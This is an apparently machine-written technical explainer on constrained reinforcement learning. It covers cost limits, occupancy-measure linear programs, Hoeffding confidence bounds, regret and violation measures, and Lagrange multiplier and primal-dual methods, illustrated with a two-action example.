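# Enforcing Safety Constraints on Reinforcement Learning Agents During Training with Noisy Feedback

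## Learning under a limit on cumulative cost

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a number that scores the outcome. Researchers have used it to control robots, play games and train language models on human preferences. The agent starts out knowing little or nothing about the effects of its actions.

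An agent may have to take a harmful action to measure the harm it does. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, mention vehicles that must not crash, bidding programs that must not exhaust an advertiser's budget and recommendation systems that must not show offensive items. Without a good simulator in which the agent can make its mistakes, these requirements apply during training as much as after it. Researchers who study this case want to know how well an agent can learn while keeping harm below a stated limit, when it can learn about harm only from noisy measurements.

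### States, policies and the limit

The usual model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process (MDP). For a robot that carries parcels through a warehouse, a *state* describes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position, its load and the people nearby. In each state the robot takes an *action*, such as driving on or slowing down. It then receives a *reward*, perhaps 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise, and the warehouse enters a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* assigns a probability to each action in every state. It is deterministic if each state has one action with probability 1, and random otherwise. An *episode* is one run of the task and lasts H steps. The agent plays T episodes and can change its policy only between them.

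A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number at each step, the *cost*, which measures harm. It also adds a *limit*, α, on the cost that an episode may accumulate on average. The standard treatment is Eitan Altman's book of 1999, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, on which nearly all later work builds. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, give the version for episodes of fixed length. Write rₕ(s, a) for the mean reward and cₕ(s, a) for the mean cost of action a in state s at step h, with each cost between 0 and 1. A policy π then has an expected total reward V(π) and an expected total cost C(π):

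V(π) = E[ Σₕ rₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ]

C(π) = E[ Σₕ cₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ]

Here E is the expectation, the average over all the chance in the policy and in the environment, and the sums run over the H steps. The optimisation problem is

maximise V(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ α.

A task with several kinds of harm has one such inequality for each. Papers state this same problem with different sign conventions. Some minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward, and *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) expresses safety as a second reward that must stay above a threshold.

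The inequality limits only the average cost over runs, so a single run can exceed the limit. Suppose the limit allows the robot two collisions per shift. A policy that causes no collisions on 99 shifts out of 100, and 200 on the remaining one, meets the limit exactly. Any guarantee in this model is therefore about averages, however strongly it is worded. A designer can still get some protection against rare disasters by assigning a cost of 1 to a disaster and 0 to everything else, and ending the episode when a disaster happens. The expected cost then equals the probability of a disaster, so α caps that probability.

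More strangely, the averaging can make the best action in one state depend on how often episodes start in another. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), shows this with a task that has two states, left and right, and in which only the first step counts. From the left state, the agent can stay and earn nothing, or move right and earn +1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward, whose average over episodes must not fall below zero. Episodes that start in the right state earn +1 on both rewards, so they can offset the −1 from moving. If every episode starts on the left, the agent must always stay there. If a quarter of the episodes start on the right, it can move in up to a third of those that start on the left, and if half start on the right, it can always move.

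In an ordinary MDP, the best action in a state does not depend on how the agent got there. This property, called Bellman's principle of optimality, lets one compute the best policy backwards from the last step. Efroni and colleagues point out that the principle can fail in a CMDP, in which case backward computation no longer works. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) gives an example in which the only optimal policy violates the principle, and adds that limits on each single run do not have this drawback.

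### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The field settled on a limit on the expected cost largely because expectations make the problem easy to solve when it is written in the right variables.

The policy's own probabilities are the wrong variables. To hit a certain shelf at step 3, the robot must have turned left at step 1 and right at step 2, so the expected cost of that collision contains the product of two of the policy's probabilities. With more steps the products get longer. The cure is to describe a policy by where it goes. Its *occupancy measure* is the collection of numbers

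qₕ(s, a) = the probability that at step h the agent is in state s and takes action a.

Expected reward and expected cost are now plain weighted sums, over all steps, states and actions:

V(π) = Σ qₕ(s, a) rₕ(s, a)

C(π) = Σ qₕ(s, a) cₕ(s, a)

Both are linear in q. *A Convex Analytic Approach to Markov Decision Processes* (Borkar, 1988) built a general theory on this change of view, treating control as optimisation over a convex set of probability measures. To see what convexity means here, suppose the agent tosses a coin before the episode and follows one of two policies according to the result. Its occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' occupancy measures, and a single policy that randomises at each step can reproduce that average.

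Not every collection of numbers is an occupancy measure, because the agent cannot be in a state that it had no way to reach. Probability has to flow through the task like water through pipes: what arrives in a state at one step must leave it at the next. Write p(s′, a′ → s) for the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s (it may differ from step to step), and μ(s) for the probability that an episode starts in s. The full problem, as Efroni and colleagues set it out, is then to maximise Σ qₕ(s, a) rₕ(s, a) under four conditions:

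- Σ qₕ(s, a) cₕ(s, a) ≤ α, which is the limit itself.
- Σₐ qₕ(s, a) = Σ p(s′, a′ → s) qₕ₋₁(s′, a′), for every state s and every step after the first, where the sum on the right runs over all s′ and a′. This is the conservation of flow.
- Σₐ q₁(s, a) = μ(s), for every state s.
- qₕ(s, a) ≥ 0 throughout.

When the objective and conditions are all linear, the problem is a linear program, and fast, reliable solvers for these have existed for decades. The solution gives a policy that takes action a in state s at step h with probability qₕ(s, a) / Σ_b qₕ(s, b). The program has one unknown for each combination of step, state and action, so a task with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps has 8,000 unknowns, a small number for such solvers. A robot with a camera has far too many states for anyone to write the program down, which is one reason practical methods work differently.

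Solving such a problem is easy only if the policy may randomise. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* includes a proof that, for tasks with discounted rewards, even deciding whether some deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in all cases. It also notes that randomness can be hard to sell, since an engineer may have to explain why a car acted differently on Monday and Tuesday in the same situation. But little randomness may be needed. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that if a problem with M constraints has a solution, it has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With a single limit, that policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions.

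### A task with two actions

The smallest interesting case has one state, one step and two actions. The risky action has reward 1 and mean cost 0.9. The cautious action has reward 0 and mean cost 0.1. The limit is 0.5.

A policy here is a single number, the probability x of the risky action, and the occupancy measure consists of x and 1 − x. The expected reward is x. The expected cost is

C = 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x,

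which stays at or below 0.5 as long as x ≤ 0.5. Since the reward rises with x, the best policy takes each action half the time and earns 0.5 per episode. Of the two deterministic policies, "always risky" breaks the limit and "always cautious" earns nothing. An engineer who refused to randomise would give up the whole reward.

The example also shows that the limit does little to restrict a single run. Suppose that the cost of a run is either 0 or 1, so that a mean of 0.9 means a cost of 1 in nine runs out of ten. Under the best policy, half of all runs then have a cost of 1, which is twice the limit, but the policy satisfies the constraint exactly. Even "always cautious" produces a cost of 1 in one run out of ten.

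That policy has the lowest expected cost available, 0.1, which is 0.4 below the limit. This distance is the *Slater margin*, ρ, named after a condition in convex optimisation which here requires that some policy keep every cost strictly below its limit. With several constraints, a policy's margin is its smallest distance below any limit, and ρ is the largest margin that any policy achieves. A large ρ means the task leaves room for mistakes.

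### What the agent sees

The discussion so far assumed known mean costs and transition probabilities, which the learning agent does not have. Instead, it receives *bandit feedback*, named after the "one-armed bandit", the slot machine whose player learns only about the lever she pulls. In *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024), as in the work of Stradi and colleagues, the agent observes rewards and costs only for the states and actions it visited during the episode.

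In the two-action task, this means the agent never sees 0.9 or 0.1, only a 0 or a 1 after each action. One draw proves very little, since the risky action looks harmless one time in ten. An agent that always takes the cautious action learns nothing about the risky one, so it cannot get better information by staying safe and waiting.

How many draws does it need? Let the agent try one action n times, let X̄ be the average of the costs that it sees, and let c be the true mean. The question is how likely X̄ is to miss c by some width w or more. For any positive number u, Markov's inequality, applied to the exponential of the error, gives

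P(X̄ − c ≥ w) ≤ e^(−unw) · ( E[e^(u(X − c))] )ⁿ,

where X is a single draw. A lemma due to Wassily Hoeffding states that for a quantity between 0 and 1 the expectation on the right is at most e^(u²/8). The bound becomes e^(−unw + nu²/8). It is smallest at u = 4w, where it equals e^(−2nw²). Errors in the other direction obey the same bound, so

P(|X̄ − c| ≥ w) ≤ 2e^(−2nw²).

Now let δ be the risk of error that one is prepared to accept, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for w:

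w = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ), or equivalently n = ln(2/δ) / 2w².

This w is the Hoeffding confidence width. The interval from X̄ − w to X̄ + w is a *confidence bound*, which contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. For a width of 0.05 at 99% confidence, δ is 0.01, ln(2/δ) is about 5.30, and 2w² is 0.005, so the agent needs about 1,060 samples of each action. Halving the width takes four times as many, about 4,240.

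Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution between 0 and 1, and one pays for that generality. Costs that come out as 1 nine times in ten vary less than the worst case, and the usual normal approximation would put the number nearer to 240. Authors of proofs mostly accept the waste, at least for costs, because the bound is simple and never relies on an approximation. They also need more from it than the calculation above provides. The agent consults its estimates in every episode, for every action, and a proof has to cover the chance that any of them fails at any time. Stradi and colleagues therefore use the width

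√( 4 ln(T·|X|·|A|·m / δ) / N ),

where |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, m is the number of constraints and N is the number of episodes in which the agent has visited the state and action in question. With one decision state, two actions, one limit, 100,000 episodes and the same δ of 0.01, a width of 0.05 takes about 26,900 visits instead of 1,060. Most of the increase comes from a looser constant, and a factor of about three comes from covering all episodes and actions at once. The proofs are valid all the same, but an agent that used these widths literally would learn very slowly.

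An agent can act on a confidence bound in two opposite ways. Suppose its averages are exactly right, 0.9 and 0.1, with a width of 0.05 around each. A *pessimistic* agent assumes costs of 0.95 and 0.15, so it takes the risky action with probability 0.4375. Its true expected cost is 0.45, which is safe, but it gives up a little reward. An *optimistic* agent assumes costs of 0.85 and 0.05, so it takes the risky action with probability 0.5625. Its true expected cost is 0.55, which breaks the limit, but it collects more samples of the action it has to learn about.

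Longer tasks add another source of error because the agent must also estimate the transition probabilities. A mistake about where the robot goes at step 1 affects the expected cost of every later step. The reasoning also assumes that samples are correct on average. If a sensor reads systematically low, more samples reduce the uncertainty around the estimate, but the estimate stays too low.

### Regret and two ways to count violations

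While the estimates are still rough the agent will make mistakes of two sorts: it will earn less than it could have, and it will exceed the limit. Researchers add up each sort over the whole of training. Let πₜ be the policy in episode t and π* the best policy that respects the limit. The *regret* is

Regret(T) = Σₜ ( V(π*) − V(πₜ) ),

with the sum over all T episodes. In some papers an adversary may change the rewards from one episode to the next, and π* is then the single policy that would have done best in hindsight. For the limit there are two sums in use:

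Signed violation(T) = Σₜ ( C(πₜ) − α )

Positive violation(T) = Σₜ max{ 0, C(πₜ) − α }

With several constraints, one takes the worst. All three quantities use the expected reward or cost of the current policy, not the amount observed in an individual run.

A good bound grows *sublinearly*, meaning more slowly than the number of episodes T, because the average loss per episode then shrinks towards zero. The typical rate is √T, which comes from the confidence width. After t samples the width is roughly 1/√t, so an agent that relies on the estimate can be wrong by about that much. The sum of 1/√t over T episodes is at most 2√T, which for 10,000 episodes is 200, or 0.02 per episode.

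Signed and positive violation have similar formulas but can give very different results. Suppose an agent in the two-action task alternates between "always risky" and "always cautious". Its expected costs alternate between 0.9 and 0.1, which are 0.4 above and 0.4 below the limit, so its signed violation after 1,000 episodes is zero. Its rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and average 0.5, the same as the best safe policy, so its regret is also zero. Its positive violation, however, is 500 × 0.4 = 200, and it grows in proportion to T for as long as the agent keeps alternating.

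Müller and colleagues use a case like this to argue that signed sums, which they call weak, fail to describe safety during learning, because driving too carefully in one episode does not undo a crash in the previous one. This matters in practice because algorithms that steer the policy with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on cost, tend to swing between unsafe and overcautious policies, and for a long time researchers could bound only their signed violation. Efroni and colleagues, who made the distinction prominent, refer to the "cancellation" of errors. They also define a positive version of regret, because a policy that breaks the limit can collect more reward than π* and so push the ordinary regret below zero. "Always risky", for example, has a regret of −0.5 per episode. A low regret therefore can't be judged a success without also checking the violation.

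Oddly, positive violation can differ between agents that do the same amount of harm on average. The alternating agent and an agent that tosses a fair coin in every episode both take the risky action about 500 times in 1,000, but the coin-tossing agent has a positive violation of zero. This is because the measure uses the policy's expected cost before the coin is tossed, which is exactly 0.5 in every episode. In a task this small, the difference is partly one of bookkeeping, reflecting that an observer could predict which episodes are unsafe for the alternating agent but not for the coin-tossing one. The difference matters more when the swings are long. An algorithm with a small signed violation may run a thousand unsafe episodes in a row and offset them with a thousand cautious ones, which a bound on positive violation rules out.

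### Baseline policies and their margin

To avoid any violation, even in the first episode, the agent needs a *baseline policy*, one known before learning to keep its expected cost strictly below the limit. Stradi and colleagues consider this realistic because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. They assume that the agent knows the baseline's expected cost exactly. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, require only an upper bound β on it. The *baseline margin* is d = α − β, or the smallest such difference if there are several limits.

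The baseline margin d cannot exceed the Slater margin ρ, and it may be much smaller, either because the baseline is not the safest policy or because the agent has poor information about it. In the two-action task, if the baseline is "always cautious" and the engineers can guarantee only that its expected cost is at most 0.4, then d is 0.1 although ρ is 0.4. The agent knows d from the start but not ρ.

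The size of d determines how fast the agent can begin to explore. Before it has any samples, it must allow for the possibility that the risky action costs 1 every time. If it takes that action with probability x and follows the baseline otherwise, it can be sure of staying within the limit only if x + 0.4(1 − x) ≤ 0.5, which means x ≤ 1/6. If the engineers had vouched for a baseline cost of 0.1, the same calculation would allow x = 4/9. If the agent never revised its rate, collecting the 1,060 samples of the risky action would take about 6,360 episodes at the first rate and about 2,390 at the second. A sensible agent would revise its rate as the estimates improved, but its early exploration would still be slow, which is why nearly every regret bound for agents that must be safe throughout contains inverse powers of d and ρ.

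### Three guarantees under one name

Researchers often claim to enforce "hard constraints", as opposed to soft ones, for which only the signed violation is bounded. Stradi and colleagues observe that researchers use the phrase for three different guarantees, and they study all three. The guarantees differ in the harm they permit and the assumptions they require.

| Guarantee | What it still permits | What it assumes |
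|---|---|---|
| Positive violation grows more slowly than T | Unsafe episodes without end, with an average excess that shrinks towards zero | Some policy meets the limit |
| Positive violation stays below a constant | A fixed total excess, however long training lasts | Some policy stays strictly below the limit; the agent need not know it |
| No violation in any episode | No episode whose expected cost exceeds the limit | The agent knows a baseline policy and its expected cost, or a bound on that cost |

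The differences are large in practice. If the positive violation is exactly √T, ignoring the constants in real bounds, it comes to 100 over 10,000 episodes of the two-action task, the equivalent of 250 episodes of "always risky". Over a million episodes it comes to 1,000, or 2,500 such episodes. The unsafe share falls from 2.5% to 0.25%, but the number of unsafe episodes rises tenfold. The total of 100 could also come from an agent that exceeds the limit by 0.01 in each of the 10,000 episodes. A bound on the sum cannot distinguish between these two cases, and which is worse depends on whether small excesses do harm in the application.

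All three guarantees hold only with high probability, because they rest on confidence bounds that can fail. For the guarantee of no violation in any episode, the failure probability δ applies to the whole training run. With δ at 0.01, a laboratory that trained a hundred agents should be prepared for about one run in which the guarantee does not hold, and the theorem places no bound on the number of unsafe episodes in that run.

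## Lagrange multiplier methods and what is proved about them

The linear program in occupancy measures finds the best safe policy when a task is small and its probabilities are known. For larger tasks, most practitioners replace the limit on cost with a penalty subtracted from the reward. The penalty per unit of cost is the *Lagrange multiplier*, λ. The algorithm raises λ while the policy's cost is above the limit, lowers it while the cost is below the limit, and otherwise relies on ordinary reinforcement learning.

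### Putting a price on cost

The *Lagrangian* of the constrained problem is

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ ( C(π) − α ), with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrangian L subtracts λ for every unit of expected cost above the limit α and adds λ for every unit below it. For a fixed λ, the term λα is constant, so maximising L means maximising the expected sum of rₕ − λcₕ. This is an ordinary MDP problem with a single reward, so Bellman's principle holds again and standard MDP algorithms apply.

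To see which λ is the right one, imagine an opponent who looks at the agent's policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy meets the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves V(π). If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent raises λ without end and L falls to minus infinity. An agent that maximises L against this opponent therefore solves the original problem. The *dual problem* reverses the order of play. The opponent commits to a price, the agent responds with its best policy, and the opponent looks for the price that leaves the agent with least:

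minimise D(λ) over λ ≥ 0, where D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

For every λ ≥ 0, D(λ) is at least V(π*), because the agent can always choose π*, which meets the limits and so has no net penalty. Every D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best safe reward, and the dual problem is to find the smallest such bound. This problem is convenient to solve because it has only one unknown per limit and D is convex however complicated the task, since it is a maximum of functions that are each linear in λ.

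In the two-action task, where x is the probability of the risky action, the Lagrangian is x − λ(0.1 + 0.8x − 0.5), which one can rearrange into

L(x, λ) = 0.5 − 0.8 (x − 0.5)(λ − 1.25).

If λ is below 1.25, the agent's best response is x = 1 and D(λ) = 1 − 0.4λ. If λ is above 1.25, the best response is x = 0 and D(λ) = 0.4λ. The two lines meet at λ = 1.25, where D reaches its minimum of 0.5, which equals the best safe reward. At this λ the two actions have the same value, since 1 − 1.25 × 0.9 and 0 − 1.25 × 0.1 both equal −0.125. This λ is also the rate at which the best safe reward rises with the limit. Raising the limit by 0.01 allows x to rise by 0.0125, which increases the reward by 0.0125.

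The pair x = 0.5 and λ = 1.25 is a *saddle point*. With λ held at 1.25, no other x gives a higher L, and with x held at 0.5, no other λ gives a lower one. But when λ is 1.25, every x gives the same L, including x = 1, whose cost of 0.9 is far over the limit. Maximizing L at the correct λ therefore does not distinguish safe policies from unsafe ones, which causes most of the difficulties with these methods.

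### Why the dual problem gives the right answer

The minimum of D can be strictly greater than the best safe reward. The difference is the *duality gap*, and *strong duality* means that this gap is zero. Strong duality is a textbook result for maximising a concave function over a convex set when some policy stays strictly below every limit. But the expected reward in a CMDP is not concave in the policy. Suppose the warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering its parcel, which requires turning left at step 1 and then right at step 2. If it makes the first turn with probability x and the second with probability y, its expected reward is xy. This is 1 when x = y = 1 and 0 when x = y = 0, but only a quarter at the midpoint between these policies, where a concave function would be at least a half.

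Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) showed in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is still zero for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon, even with continuous states and actions. Let P(α) be the best reward available when the limit is α. By a known theorem, strong duality holds if there is a positive Slater margin and P is concave. To show that P is concave, they take two limits, the best policy for each, and the average of the two policies' occupancy measures. Occupancy measures form a convex set, so some policy has exactly this average as its occupancy measure. By linearity, that policy earns the average of the two rewards and respects the average of the two limits. The best policy for the average limit does at least as well, so P is concave. In the robot example, the averaged occupancy measure belongs to a policy that turns left half the time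 and always turns right after doing so, which earns a half rather than a quarter.

This is enough because at every point of a concave curve there is a straight line that touches the curve and never goes below it. The slope of the line at the given limit is the optimal multiplier λ*. If the curve were not concave, some points would have no such line, and no single multiplier would lead to the best safe policy there.

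In the two-action task, an agent that knows λ* exactly can still choose "always risky". *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) draws the natural inference that a constrained problem seems no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the fairly simple task of finding the multipliers. The two-action task shows that this is right for the value of the problem but not for the policy.

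Practical policies are usually neural networks, which cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues call a family of policies ε-universal if for every policy there is a member of the family whose action probabilities, in each state, differ from it by at most ε in total. They proved that the dual problem restricted to such a family has a value at most

(R₀ + λ_ε R₁) · ε / (1 − γ)

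below the best unrestricted safe reward. Here γ is the discount factor, R₀ and R₁ are bounds on the reward and the cost per step, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier of a slightly tightened problem. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01, both bounds equal to 1 and a multiplier of 1.25, the loss is at most 2.25, out of total rewards that can reach 100.

Paternain and colleagues note that the networks in common use are not universal in this sense, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. A bell curve cannot put half its weight on each of two distant actions, which a constrained optimum may require. Deterministic policies are an extreme case. In the two-action task, the best safe deterministic policy earns 0 while the dual value stays at 0.5, so the gap is as large as the entire reward.

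### How the Slater margin limits the price

A multiplier that could grow without bound would be hard to analyse and would drown out the reward. The Slater margin rules this out. Let π̄ be a policy whose cost is ρ below the limit. By strong duality V(π*) equals D(λ*), which is at least L(π̄, λ*), and this in turn is V(π̄) + λ*ρ. Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ B, where B = ( V(π*) − V(π̄) ) / ρ ≤ H/ρ.

The last step holds because rewards lie between 0 and 1. With several limits, the same bound applies to the sum of the multipliers. If every safe policy is only just below the limit, the multiplier may have to be very large. In the two-action task, the safest policy has a reward of 0 and a margin of 0.4, so B = 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, which happens to equal λ*. The cruder bound H/ρ gives 2.5.

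### Dual descent

The dual problem has a direct algorithm, which repeats three steps:

1. Find the policy πₜ that maximises the expected sum of r − λₜc, with any reinforcement learning method.
2. Measure its excess cost, gₜ = C(πₜ) − α.
3. Set λₜ₊₁ = max{ 0, λₜ + η gₜ }, where η is a small step size.

The excess cost is the downhill direction of D, so the multiplier update is ordinary gradient descent on a convex function. Paternain and colleagues proved that the dual value comes close to the best safe reward after a number of updates inversely proportional to the allowed error. They assumed that the learning method in step 1 always gets within a fixed distance of the best policy for the current multiplier, which no one can check for a large network. They tested the algorithm on a grid where the agent must reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges and must avoid the shorter, unsafe one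 with 99% probability. The duality gap vanished when they solved step 1 exactly. With a single step of policy improvement instead, it shrank more slowly and only to near zero, though the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. Coarser policies, which treated groups of squares as one state, left a larger gap, and the coarsest did not learn the task.

A short proof shows what the algorithm achieves over T episodes when costs are known, and why the violation in the result is the signed one. Fix any comparison price λ ≥ 0. Cutting off at zero can only bring λₜ₊₁ closer to λ, so (λₜ₊₁ − λ)² ≤ (λₜ + ηgₜ − λ)². Expanding the square and adding up all episodes, starting from λ₁ = 0, gives

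Σₜ gₜ (λ − λₜ) ≤ λ²/(2η) + (η/2) Σₜ gₜ².

Because πₜ is the best policy for the price λₜ, V(πₜ) − λₜgₜ is at least V(π*), so the regret in episode t is at most −λₜgₜ. Together with |gₜ| ≤ H this yields

Regret(T) + λ Σₜ gₜ ≤ λ²/(2η) + ηH²T/2.

Setting λ = 0 bounds the regret by ηH²T/2. For the violation, set λ = 2B. Policies that break the limit can gain at most λ* ≤ B in reward per unit of excess, so at least B·Σgₜ remains on the left, and

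Σₜ gₜ ≤ 2B/η + ηH²T/(2B).

When η is proportional to 1/√T, both bounds grow like √T. This proof uses only the sum of the excess costs, in which negative terms offset positive ones.

This offsetting occurs when dual descent runs on the two-action task with η = 0.1. While λ is below 1.25, the agent always takes the risky action and λ rises by 0.04 per episode, reaching 1.24 after 31 episodes. The next risky episode raises λ to 1.28, where the cautious action is better. One cautious episode then lowers it back to 1.24, and the cycle repeats. Over the next 1,000 episodes, the signed violation is 0 and the positive violation is 200, the same as for the alternating agent described earlier. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 1.25 but does not stop the policy from jumping between x = 0 and x = 1, because no value of λ makes an intermediate x strictly better than both.

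### The primal-dual update

Solving a whole reinforcement learning problem for each change in price is expensive. Primal-dual methods improve the policy a little and then adjust the price a little. In the standard version, which Müller and colleagues call the vanilla scheme, let Q(s, a) be the expected sum of r − λc from the current step onwards if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. Each round has two updates:

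- Policy: multiply the probability of each action by exp(η Q(s, a)), then rescale the probabilities in each state so that they sum to 1.
- Multiplier: add η times the excess cost to λ, then cut the result off below at 0 and above at a cap λ_max.

The exponential update shifts probability towards actions with a higher penalised reward at the current multiplier λ, and never makes a probability exactly zero. In the two-action task, it multiplies the odds x/(1 − x) by exp(η(1 − 0.8λ)). The policy now changes smoothly, so one might hope it would settle at x = 0.5.

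It does not. Suppose x starts at 0.5 and λ at 0, with η = 0.1 and a cap of 2.5. The agent benefits from the risky action while λ is below 1.25, so x climbs to about 0.95 by the time λ reaches that value. Then x stops rising, but it is still far too high, so λ keeps increasing to about 2.5. By then x has fallen back to 0.5, and it continues down to about 0.05 before λ is low enough for x to rise again. A full cycle takes roughly 190 episodes, about half of which are unsafe and occur consecutively. λ rises by 2.5 during the unsafe half, and each unit of violation raises it by 0.1, so the positive violation in one cycle adds up to about 25. Over 1,000 episodes it comes to roughly 130. With η = 0.01, the cycle takes ten times as long and the average positive violation per episode stays the same.

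The product form of the Lagrangian explains this. The update to x depends only on how far λ is from 1.25, and the update to λ depends only on how far x is from 0.5. Neither update pulls its variable towards its own target, so the two variables circle the saddle point. Müller and colleagues point out that researchers have observed such swings in practice, and that the swings come from the optimisation method and not from weak analysis.

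The cap on the multiplier keeps Q bounded, but if it is too low, the multiplier can never deter the agent. Efroni and colleagues set the cap to B, but the convex optimisation lemma they use to bound the violation requires at least 2λ*. In the two-action task B equals λ*, so a multiplier capped at B could at most make the agent indifferent. With the swing above, x would rise to about 0.95 and stay there, breaking the limit in every later episode. Doubling the cap fixes the argument and changes the bounds only by a constant. Efroni and colleagues note that larger caps also work.

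### Learning with estimated costs: four algorithms

The work above assumed that the agent knows its costs and transition probabilities. Efroni and colleagues dropped this assumption and compared multiplier methods with linear programming under the same conditions. All four of their algorithms are optimistic about both rewards and costs. As long as the confidence bounds hold, this optimism ensures that the agent always estimates the optimal policy π* to be safe, and so never rules it out. It also ensures that the agent's estimate of the reward it can achieve is never below V(π*), so any shortfall in actual reward must come from something the agent has not yet measured well.

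*OptCMDP* chooses the policy together with the most favourable transition probabilities within their confidence intervals. This is still a linear program if the variables are the probabilities of each state, action and next state, but for the task with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the number of variables rises from 8,000 to 800,000. *OptCMDP-bonus* returns to the smaller program by planning with the average transition frequencies. To cover the uncertainty about transitions, it subtracts an extra allowance from each cost and adds a matching bonus to the rewards.

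*OptDual-CMDP* performs dual descent with optimistic estimates. In each episode, it solves an ordinary MDP for the current Lagrange multiplier, choosing favourable transition probabilities as part of the solution, then updates the multiplier using the optimistic estimate of the constraint violation. *OptPrimalDual-CMDP* requires the least computation. It evaluates the current policy with exploration bonuses included, truncates values at zero so that large bonuses cannot make them impossibly low, and applies the exponential policy update and the capped multiplier update.

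In the bounds, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, J is the largest number of states that can follow any one state and action, m is the number of limits, and W = √(SAJH⁴T). The printed bounds show no separate factor for A, but the counting lemma behind them has one. In the paper, ρ denotes B, the bound on the multiplier, not a margin. The table omits logarithms, constant factors and terms that do not grow with T.

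| Algorithm | Work per episode | Regret | Violation | Kind of violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Linear program, about S²AH unknowns | W | W | Positive |
| OptCMDP-bonus | Linear program, about SAH unknowns | W | W | Positive |
| OptDual-CMDP | One ordinary MDP with uncertain transitions | W + BH√(mT) | (1 + 1/B)√m · W | Signed |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | Evaluation of the current policy | W + (1 + mB)H²√T | (1 + 1/B)√m · W + mH²√T | Signed |

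All eight bounds grow like √T, so the most important difference is in the last column. The linear programming methods bound the positive versions of both regret and violation, while the multiplier methods bound only the signed versions. A small Slater margin ρ raises regret only for the multiplier methods, because B can be as large as H/ρ.

The difference comes from what each method enforces in a single episode. OptCMDP always plays a policy whose *estimated* cost is within the limit, so the true cost exceeds the limit by at most the error in the estimate. This error is never negative under optimistic estimates, so the bound does not rely on errors in different episodes cancelling out, and it shrinks as the agent gathers data. A multiplier method plays whichever policy scores best under the current multiplier, without checking whether that policy is within the limit, even by its own estimates.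 In the two-action task, an optimistic agent with accurate averages and a confidence width w exceeds the limit by exactly w. With the simple Hoeffding width at 99% confidence, this adds up to about 130 over 1,000 episodes, compared with 200 for dual descent, and to roughly 1,400 over 100,000 episodes, compared with 20,000.

Efroni and colleagues believed the difference was not an artefact of their proofs, and left open whether any multiplier method could bound the positive violation. Müller and colleagues later proved that a regularised method can. Their method adds terms that pull the policy and the multiplier towards the saddle point.

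The guarantee for the linear programming methods is also of limited practical use. For the task with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, and with J = 4, W is 16,000√T. OptCMDP's bound adds a constant term of (√J + H)H²SA, about 3.5 million. No policy can exceed a limit by more than 20 in an episode of 20 steps, so the bound is uninformative until it falls below 20T, which takes about 960,000 episodes even ignoring constant factors and logarithms. For OptCMDP-bonus the constant term is over a trillion. The algorithms probably do far better than these worst-case figures, but an engineer could not use those figures to certify a training run.

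### The averaged policy

Defenders of multiplier methods have a good reply to the complaint about signed bounds, which is that the swings also cancel in a policy the agent can use. This policy's occupancy measure is the average over all T episodes, so its expected reward and cost are the averages over training. If the signed violation is at most C√T for some constant C, this policy exceeds the limit by at most C/√T. In the two-action task, the average of "always risky" and "always cautious" is x = 0.5, the exact optimum.

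This is enough for training in a simulator, where unsafe episodes harm nobody. A signed bound can also be the right measure when only the total money or energy used over many episodes matters, because episodes that use less offset those that use more. Neither case covers a robot that learns among people.

Even in a simulator, someone has to construct the averaged policy, because the agent may never have followed it. One way is to store every policy from training and draw one at random before each episode. Drawing only once in the two-action task would leave an even chance of running "always risky" forever. The other way is to average the occupancy measures and convert the result into a policy, which requires good estimates of the transition probabilities. Averaging the action probabilities in each state is not equivalent, as the example of the robot that must turn left and then right shows,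 and neither is averaging neural network weights. In practice, people tend to keep the last policy, but for the basic multiplier methods there is no proof that this policy is safe.

### Where duality itself fails

Strong duality relied on one occupancy measure determining both reward and cost. This no longer holds when the designer is unsure how the environment behaves and wants a worst-case guarantee. For instance, a robot's motors may wear out, so that the same command has different effects a year later. In a *robust* CMDP, the transition probabilities may be anything in a given set. The designer evaluates the reward under the transitions that are worst for the reward and the cost under those that are worst for the cost, and the two can differ.

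Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, constructed a two-state task with a nonzero duality gap. The task can be pictured as a machine that earns 1 in each step it works but must also spend enough time in maintenance. In each working step, the controller either carries on or requests maintenance. A request succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and maintenance lasts one step. Each step counts half as much as the one before. The worst case for earnings is that requests succeed often, while the worst case for maintenance is that they succeed rarely.

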